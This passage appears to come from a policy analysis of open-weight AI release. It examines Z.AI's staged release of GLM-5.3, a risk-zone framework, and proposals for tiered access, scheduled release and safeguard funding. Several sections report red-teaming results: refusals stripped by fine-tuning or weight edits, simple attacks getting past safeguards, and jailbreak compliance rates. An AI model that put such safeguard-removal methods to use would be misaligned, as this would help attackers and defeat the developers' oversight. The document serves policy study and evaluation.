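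The Chinese company Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, used staged release for its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Three months later it published a general standard, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain how a developer should decide whether to publish a model's weights, restrict access or hold the model back. Z.AI publishes some of the strongest open models, so its agreement that some models should stay private means more than the same view from a company that sells only closed models.

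### Four things that set the threshold

The framework covers only open models whose dangerous abilities approach those of the best models anywhere. For these, Tse and colleagues consider four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people use the model, and who can oversee them. With open weights this could be a hospital, a hobbyist's computer or anything in between.
- **Threat source:** who or what might cause harm. Attackers range from ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks to groups with money, data and computing power comparable to a developer's.
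- **Enabling capability:** what the model can contribute to a particular harm when nothing holds it back. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, which is K(C) in the notation used earlier.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better cyber defences or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

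A model crosses the threshold when the first three together create more risk than the fourth can absorb.

Under this approach, an open model crosses the threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because its developer gives up control over access and exposes it to every kind of attacker. Most attackers don't need the skill to remove the safeguards themselves, because one professional team can do it and share the altered copy.

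Suppose the limit is a score of 60 on an ability scale from 0 to 100. A hosted model that scores 55 is under the limit if its developer can stop people from retraining it, but an open model with the same score is over the limit if fine-tuning raises it to 70. If fine-tuning always adds 15 points, an open model has to score below 45 when it is released to stay under the limit.

But a developer that has already fine-tuned a test copy and measured 70 should compare that result with 60, not 45, or it will count the same tampering twice. The developer might still lower the threshold somewhat, because nobody can monitor downloaded copies for misuse. Tse and colleagues ask for both a worst-case measurement and a lower threshold but don't discuss the overlap.

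The threshold can move as society's resilience changes. A model that is too dangerous to release this year might be acceptable next year, once software companies have fixed the flaws it can exploit. Open models can speed this up by giving defenders better tools, though Tse and colleagues say the net effect depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers gain new abilities. They assess the resilience of the society that receives the model, but published weights become available in every country at once, including those with the weakest defences.

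Tse and colleagues recommend judging the four dimensions together instead of testing each one separately. This doesn't produce a numerical score, and they accept that different people will reach different conclusions about the same model.

### Green, yellow and red

The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered copies with no safeguards | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
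| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take further measures | Release in stages or restrict access |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, meaning it could lead to an outcome defined as unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

The red lines come from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI.

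A model can be green without any durable safeguard, since the test is whether copies with their safeguards removed are acceptable. Durability matters for models that would be dangerous without their safeguards, because the risk that remains after release depends largely on whether the refusal training survives. Qi and colleagues found that tests can overstate how well it survives, so Tse and colleagues want developers to report risk estimates for open models with more uncertainty than estimates for hosted ones.

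Suppose a developer treats scores below 40 as green and scores of 80 or more as red. Its model Larch scores 20 with its refusals in place and 70 without them. If outside tests show that the refusals survive a realistic attack, Larch is green. If the refusals are easy to remove, it is yellow. If nobody has tested them, the true score could be anywhere from 20 to 70, and a careful developer would treat Larch as yellow until it knew more. If Larch lacks a durable safeguard, a strict durability requirement with a threshold of 60 would forbid publishing its weights, whereas the framework would first delay release or restrict access. Only a model like Hazel, which scores 85 without its refusals, goes straight to red under the framework.

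### Whether yellow still means open

The options in the yellow zone differ in whether the weights become public. A staged release can end with the weights on a public site, while hosting the model or letting only vetted researchers examine it keeps them private. Tse and colleagues argue that these options preserve many of the benefits of openness, such as outside scrutiny. But hosted access doesn't let a clinic run the model on its own machines, and a model that only approved people can download isn't an open-weight model as defined here.

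Gated downloads are also less secure than they look. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. A developer that sends weights to hundreds of approved users has to trust all of them and their computer security.

Whether yellow leads to open weights therefore depends on what moves a model to green. There seem to be three ways this could happen. Tests during the early stages might show that the model is less dangerous than the developer feared, the developer might find a better safeguard, or defenders might fix the flaws that the model could exploit. If none of these happens, the model is as dangerous at the end of the delay as it was at the start. Tse and colleagues don't say how much has to change before the developer can publish, so one company could keep a model in the yellow zone forever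 while another releases a similar one after two weeks.

The red zone is almost a capability ceiling, because a developer must not publish a model that attackers could push past a red line. Unlike a fixed ceiling, it can be raised by better defences, and the developer can re-evaluate a suspended model. The rule comes too late for a model found to be in the red zone only after release. For that case, Tse and colleagues can suggest only measures by hosting sites and the rest of society.

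### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of staged release. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners would first test it in controlled settings.

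Z.AI built GLM-5.3 by further training the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had published in June. The training included practice at finding vulnerabilities. On the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI writes that the model's cyber ability developed faster than it expected. The results on the card include two tests of that ability. CyberGym measures how well a model finds known flaws in software, and ExploitBench measures how far it gets in turning flaws into working attacks.

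| Z.AI's own results | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 (open) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was well behind them at exploiting flaws. It was 22 points ahead of Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, so a marginal-risk test might have counted against it. Filtering the original training data would not have prevented these gains, which came later in training. Z.AI could have left out the cyber exercises, although practice at ordinary programming might have produced some of the same skill.

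According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI gave security partners access first, then widened access through its own service, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. However, My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reported that the model was available through Z.AI's coding products and paid service from launch. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the cheapest coding subscription at $18 a month. If these reports are right, ordinary customers could use some version of GLM-5.3 while the partners were still testing it.

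Z.AI kept to its timetable, and IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that it released the weights after about two weeks. The licence requires some large companies that host models for others to pass a security review by Z.AI. This gives Z.AI some influence over businesses that follow its terms, but none over a criminal who runs the model privately.

### What the evidence shows about its safeguards

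Z.AI said it protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the training stays with a downloaded copy, and Z.AI acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people modified or used such copies.

The model card contains many results for coding and cyber ability but none for refusals or tampering. Z.AI also does not appear to have published its security partners' findings, so outsiders can't tell what the partners tried or whether Z.AI changed the model in response. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release, but there is apparently no public evidence of that step in their own example. They cite only Z.AI's post of 14 August for their account of the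 release. That post set out a plan, so it can't be used to confirm that the company later completed the evaluations.

In outside testing, the security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3's official release 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had not modified the model, so on these tasks it had few safeguards for tamper resistance to protect.

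Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in most of their simulated tests. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers also weakened the model's refusals by altering its weights, and that it still performed most normal tasks. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in these results, but Irregular's test supports the same conclusion.

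The one small sign that Z.AI changed something is a Hugging Face discussion titled *More refusals than 5.2*, in which a user complains that GLM-5.3 refuses more requests than GLM-5.2. The model could refuse more often in ordinary conversations and still accept long technical tasks. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits when it worked as an agent, and Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 still has this weakness. No public test has shown that any safeguard in GLM-5.3 is durable.

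It is less clear how dangerous the model is without effective safeguards. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate Irregular tests, so GLM-5.3 was far behind them in long attacks. Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source code. Code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Scores on public software may therefore overstate how well the model finds flaws in code it has never seen.

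DeepLearning.AI's article suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat. It cited a joint test by American and British government institutes in which Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. That result is little reassurance about the newer GLM-5.3, which was much stronger than Kimi K3 on that benchmark. Anthropic also later found GLM-5.3 about as good as its own Mythos Preview at some kinds of exploit development.

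### What two weeks could achieve

The delay was most likely to help by letting defenders fix flaws before attackers had the weights. Z.AI said its GLM models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and it offered to scan other projects for bugs. At launch, only 53 of the findings (about 2%) were public, and most of the rest were under embargo while the company notified the affected projects. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. Many of the flaws Z.AI had found were probably still unfixed two weeks after launch, when anyone could download the model and use it to look for them.

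Anthropic gave defenders more time by offering Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations from April. Those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.AI released GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after that programme began. The gap between closed and open models therefore gave defenders far more warning than Z.AI's delay did, but that warning is getting shorter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap in cyber ability of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and its later estimate was four to seven months.

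Z.AI also made the delay less effective by publishing a smaller version of the model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main weights were still on hold. DeepLearning.AI's article reports that the smaller model had the permissive MIT licence. Kumari writes that in Anthropic's later tests, this version also built a working exploit from known flaws. Holding back only the larger model would have protected people only from any abilities the smaller one lacked.

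It is unclear how much the tests could have changed, because Z.AI announced before they were finished that the weights "will be publicly available soon in two weeks", as quoted by SemiAnalysis. The company might have postponed the release again if its partners had found something terrible, but it never said publicly what kind of result would lead it to do so. As in the earlier example of Rowan, waiting for evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision.

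The release did set a precedent. A researcher at Concordia AI said in August that, as far as they knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. If other developers adopt the practice with longer delays, the precedent could matter more than the effect of the two-week delay on GLM-5.3 itself. The researcher was not quite an outsider, though, since Concordia AI later wrote the framework with Z.AI.

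### A standard written by a seller

Z.AI's commercial interests affect how much to rely on the framework's judgements, though they don't make it wrong. The company reportedly has $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, helped by strong sales of models that customers run on their own premises, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. It has a reason to want standards that let it keep publishing model weights. A short delay costs it little, because it can sell hosted access in the meantime.

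Parts of the framework do go against those interests. It requires developers to test a model after hostile fine-tuning, which Z.AI has not publicly shown it did for GLM-5.3. The red zone would also stop Z.AI from releasing a sufficiently dangerous model, regardless of customer demand. But the framework is voluntary and carries no penalties. The developer chooses the zone and decides when a stage is over, without needing an outside examiner to agree.

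A law could adopt the framework's zones and give those decisions to someone else. It would also need numerical thresholds and a rule for leaving the yellow zone, neither of which the framework provides. Without that rule, whether the yellow zone is a formality or a de facto ban could depend on how strict the regulator is.

Under staged release, even a strict examiner can hold a model back only before the final stage, when its weights are made public. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about two months by 30 October, when Help Net Security reported Irregular's results. The model's Hugging Face page has listed more than 410,000 downloads in one month, as well as 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones made by other people. Moving GLM-5.3 to the red zone that autumn would not have affected any of those copies.

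## Two compromise proposals: tiered openness and scheduled release after independent tests

Z.AI decided for itself when GLM-5.3 was ready for release. Two think tanks have proposed standards that would give outsiders more say in such decisions. The Centre for Future Generations in Brussels wants AI safety institutes to set common thresholds for how widely a developer may share a model. The Manhattan Institute in New York wants American AI companies to publish open-weight models on a regular schedule, as long as each one first passes independent tests. Under both proposals, a dangerous model could stay private, but a developer wouldn't have to build a safeguard that nobody can remove.

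### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

In *Beyond the Binary*, their report for the Brussels centre, Özcan and colleagues describe several levels of access:

- Anyone can download most models, as now. Many existing models would probably count as low-risk, so developers wouldn't have to withdraw them.
- If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, only researchers with checked credentials can download the weights. UK Biobank already does something similar with volunteers' health data.
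- In a sandbox, researchers can experiment with a model without direct access to its weights.
- Some future models might be too dangerous to share in any of these ways, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

Before opening a model, the developer would need credible evidence that it can control the model's risks. Özcan and colleagues recommend a safety case, a method used by the UK's AI Security Institute, which combines a precise claim, evidence and an argument connecting the two. For an open-weight model, the claim might be that an attacker with $1 million can't get useful help with a pathogen from it. The evidence would include tampering tests, and the developer would have to explain why those tests resemble real attacks. Qi and colleagues' tests showed that this would be hard to do.

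Safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. The institutes might also work with intelligence agencies and use classified information about real threats. This would make the tests more realistic, but a developer might be unable to see why its model had failed. In a later article, Özcan and colleagues expect the standards to range from voluntary industry efforts to binding laws. Under a voluntary standard, the developer would still make the final decision but would no longer set the thresholds.

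One reason for common thresholds is that companies disagree about the risks of similar models. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons. The open model DeepSeek R1, updated that May, did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues admit that those benchmarks don't measure the risk Anthropic warned about, so R1 may have been less dangerous despite its higher scores.

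Experts might not agree on the thresholds either. Two reports on AI and biological weapons, one by the National Academies of Sciences and one by the RAND Corporation, concluded that the systems of the time still required a lot of expertise. But the National Academies focused on specialised biological design tools and saw less urgency, while RAND warned that general language models were rapidly approaching expert level. An institute that relied on RAND would probably set a lower threshold for language models.

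The proposal would allow the open release of a model with little dangerous ability even if anyone could remove its refusals. Above the threshold, a developer whose safeguards are easy to remove has little other evidence of safety, so its model would be limited to approved researchers or a sandbox. The model might become public later if the developer found a better way to protect it. Özcan and colleagues mention Tampering Attack Resistance and Deep-Lock, which encrypts a model's parameters so that only people with a key can modify it, but they call such methods early-stage.

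### Objections to the tiers

The problem for open-model advocates is that the restricted tiers would shut out some of the defenders Nvidia's July letter was meant to help. A large security firm could probably get approval to download a restricted model, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software might not. Özcan and colleagues reply that one serious misuse could turn the public against open models and end openness altogether, so limits on a few models may protect the rest. Nobody can test this political prediction until such a misuse happens.

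Some advocates object to any rule that lets the government stop an open release. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz answers that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model, whatever the authorities decide. He is right if some open model could cause a catastrophe once its safeguards were removed. That doesn't mean the law must restrict models far less capable than that, and the tiered proposal doesn't restrict them.

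Another section of Mowshowitz's article, headed "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This", supports the opposite objection. On that view, the verified tier is too generous, because gated weights can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did. The comparison with medical databases is only partly reassuring, because UK Biobank can cut off a researcher who breaks its rules, while no developer can cut off the people who download leaked weights.

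Özcan and colleagues have written that it is "far too early to dismiss" the efficacy of technical safeguards. The only supporting evidence so far comes from filtering the training data, and only for biology in a small model. Their point is still a valid reply to the claim that no safeguard can ever work, but it gives a regulator no reason to allow the release of a dangerous model now.

### A duty to publish in exchange for antitrust protection

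The Manhattan Institute worries instead that too few American companies publish strong open models. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5%. American releases are irregular, so a business can't plan around the next one. Leading laboratories seldom publish even their old models, partly because they fear competitors will train on the models' output.

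Those same laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so they can work together against theft and distillation. In the Manhattan Institute's October 2026 policy memo *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose that Congress create a safe harbour, a provision that shields companies from penalties if they keep to its terms. In return, laboratories that used it would publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation. Kelsey Bloom, the institute's editorial director, wrote in its *New Policy Memo* that these laboratories "should be obligated" to do so.

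The safe harbour would make release the default. At the moment, a laboratory that does nothing keeps its weights private, and nobody can demand an explanation. Under the safe harbour, a laboratory that let a release date pass would be breaking its side of the agreement unless the model had failed its evaluation.

A model must pass the tests to be released, so one that fails stays private. It is harder for Congress to decide whether the laboratory should then keep its antitrust protection. If it does, it has little reason to make the next version safer and might even prefer to fail, but if it doesn't, it will press the evaluator for a pass. A sensible rule might require the laboratory to offer a weaker version by the next scheduled date, since its duty is to publish capable versions of its models, not necessarily its most powerful one.

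*Position* (2025) proposes making that substitute the rule. Every laboratory with a frontier model would also publish a small "analog" model, distilled from the large one and trained with the same data and objectives. Outside researchers would use the small model to look for safety methods that also work on the large one. A small model would usually be less dangerous, but training it on the same data would pass on any dangerous knowledge that the developer had failed to filter out.

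The evaluator could be public or private. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* suggests either CAISI, the government's testing body, or private "Independent Verification Organizations", which two draft bills in Congress would create. The evaluator's staffing matters as much as its independence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a separate plan that would let developers launch a model if CAISI missed its testing deadline. Under that plan, an understaffed agency might not finish testing models before they launched. A release schedule creates the same problem, since each release date is also a deadline for the evaluator.

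### How narrow the safe zone is

The Manhattan Institute researchers accept that a suitable model must be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and far enough behind the frontier that it doesn't give away a company's secrets. They think such models exist, but only within a narrow range.

Open models trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months. If an American laboratory publishes a closed model's weights eight months after launch, Chinese open models will probably have caught up already, at least on cyber tasks. If it publishes after two months, it may still have an advantage, but defenders will have had little time to fix the flaws the model can find. The schedule therefore has to fit into a few months, and the evaluators need to do their work in that time too.

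The offer might not tempt the laboratories much either. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, federal agencies said in 2014 that companies could share technical information about cyber threats without much antitrust risk. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption. If he is right, a laboratory could share warnings about theft and distillation without accepting the duty to publish.

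Antitrust protection would be worth more for an agreement to slow AI development, which Amodei called for in September. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such an agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output, and that existing legal protections cover it only in part. Congress could make the bargain more attractive by covering these agreements, but it would then be protecting cooperation that antitrust officials have more reason to distrust. Congress would also have to pass the law, and Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that it was still unclear what form its work on AI would take.

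### Objections to the safe harbour

Open-model advocates can object that large laboratories would get both legal protection and influence over safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said of the general idea, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." *The “Safety” Cartel*, an article from the newsletter AI Central, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors' models can pass.

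The Manhattan Institute researchers present the duty to publish as the part of the trade that promotes competition. Once the weights are public, many companies can host the model and compete on price. This is a reasonable answer as long as the published versions are good. A laboratory could try to satisfy the duty with a model that nobody wants, so somebody would have to judge whether each release was capable as well as safe. The duty applies only to companies that choose the protection, so a start-up wouldn't need anyone's permission under this law to publish its own model.

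Supporters of strict rules have the opposite complaint, that the safe harbour would pressure evaluators to approve an irreversible release by a fixed date, while a reckless developer could avoid evaluation by not asking for protection. The Manhattan Institute researchers stress that the alternative is a market full of less secure Chinese models. In CAISI's 2025 tests, common jailbreaks got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the American models.

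Those figures are a good reason for an honest business to prefer an American model, but they are less relevant to criminals who can modify the weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model that CAISI tested, yet Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions without its guardrails have appeared since its release. Whether the bargain protects against such attackers depends on whether the evaluators test copies with the guardrails removed.

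### Paying for safeguards that last

Another way to resolve the dispute is to make durable safeguards possible. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the American government to pay for safer open models. His main proposal is an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to pay any American developer whose open-weight model meets objective standards for performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the company. He thinks the commitment would need to be tens of billions of dollars.

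This addresses a weakness in the market. A company that gives away its weights has trouble earning back what it spends on safeguards, and most of the people the safeguards protect are not its customers. Suppose a research programme costs $200 million and has a one-in-ten chance of producing a safeguard that meets the standard. Without other benefits, it is worth attempting only if success brings in more than $2 billion. A government commitment could supply that sum, and taxpayers would pay nothing if every attempt failed.

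Governments and the Gates Foundation made a similar commitment of $1.5 billion in 2009 to get pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. Drug companies already knew how to make those vaccines, but nobody yet knows how to make a safeguard that survives a well-funded attacker. The standard would also need to keep the money from going to a safeguard that withstands only its developer's own tests. A government could keep its test attacks secret and hold back part of the money until the safeguard had survived a year of attempts by outsiders to break it.

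Hedlin also suggests that government agencies could prefer secure American open models when they buy AI, and that closed laboratories could sell American open developers the right to train on their models' output. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation in Congress to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. But more demand for American models doesn't by itself make their safeguards last longer.

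Even if the programme succeeded, attackers could still use an unprotected model from elsewhere. Hedlin proposes that the United States share its methods with China, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because a reactor accident does much of its damage near the reactor, which gives the operator a strong reason to accept help, while an attacker can use a Chinese model against victims anywhere.

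### Two invented models under four rules

An invented model called Maple shows how much the results of these rules can differ. On the earlier 0-to-100 scale of dangerous ability, Maple scores 20 with its safeguards and 66 without them. Removing the safeguards costs $50,000, far more than any real safeguard has been shown to require. The best open model already available scores 62 after tampering.

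The four rules need some assumptions, because neither think tank's proposal comes with numbers of this kind:

- The absolute durability requirement applies above a score of 60 and demands safeguards that no attacker can remove.
- The budgeted requirement also applies above 60, but the cost of removing the safeguards only has to stay above $10,000 for a year.
- Under the tiers, anyone can download a model that scores below 60 after tampering, approved researchers can download one that scores from 60 to 80, and anything higher stays in a sandbox at most.
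- Under the safe harbour, there is a release date every three months. A model passes if it would add less than 10 points to what attackers can already get from open models.

Outside testing takes two months in every case.

| Rule | Can the public download Maple? | When? | On what evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute durability | No | Not with any known method | No test could be enough |
| Durability against a $10,000 attack | Yes | After two months | Removing the safeguards costs $50,000 |
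| Tiers | No, only approved researchers | Researchers after two months, the public if a later safety case succeeds | A stripped copy scores 66 |
| Safe harbour | Yes | After three months | Maple adds at most 4 points |

Maple narrowly passes the budgeted requirement. If attack costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year, the faster rate used earlier, removing Maple's safeguards will cost about $11,900 after one year and $2,800 after two.

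A more capable model, Spruce, has the same safeguards and also scores 20 with them. Without them it scores 88.

| Rule | Can the public download Spruce? | When? | On what evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute durability | No | Not with any known method | No test could be enough |
| Durability against a $10,000 attack | Yes | After two months | Removing the safeguards costs $50,000 |
| Tiers | No, sandbox at most | Only if a new safeguard keeps its score below 60 after tampering, or the institutes change the threshold | A stripped copy scores 88 |
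| Safe harbour | Not at first, so the laboratory offers a weaker version | When open models have nearly caught up | Spruce adds 26 points |

Suppose the best rival open model improves by two points a month. After nine months it scores 80, so Spruce adds only 8 points and can be released on the third release date. In this version, the safe harbour delays a dangerous model but doesn't block it permanently. At the same rate, the rival scores 68 by Maple's release date, slightly above Maple. Publishing Maple then gives attackers almost nothing new, but customers may not have much use for it.

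The result also depends heavily on the evaluator's pass mark. If a model had to score below 60 after tampering, both Maple and Spruce would fail. The laboratory could then publish only models that score lower on dangerous ability than the 62 already available. Such models could still attract customers if they were better at ordinary work, but the developer would have to separate useful abilities from dangerous ones, which is especially difficult in cybersecurity.

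The budgeted requirement has the strangest result, treating Maple and Spruce alike, because it is based only on the cost of removing the safeguards and not on how much an attacker gains by removing them. A criminal group might not spend $50,000 to get from a score of 62 to 66, but it might well do so to reach 88. A better rule would raise the budget with the danger, for example to $1 million for models that score above 80. If removal costs fell at the same rate, Spruce's developer would then need safeguards that cost at least $4.2 million to remove on the day of release, 84 times as much as they do now. A commitment like the one Hedlin proposes could offer a payment for reaching that figure.
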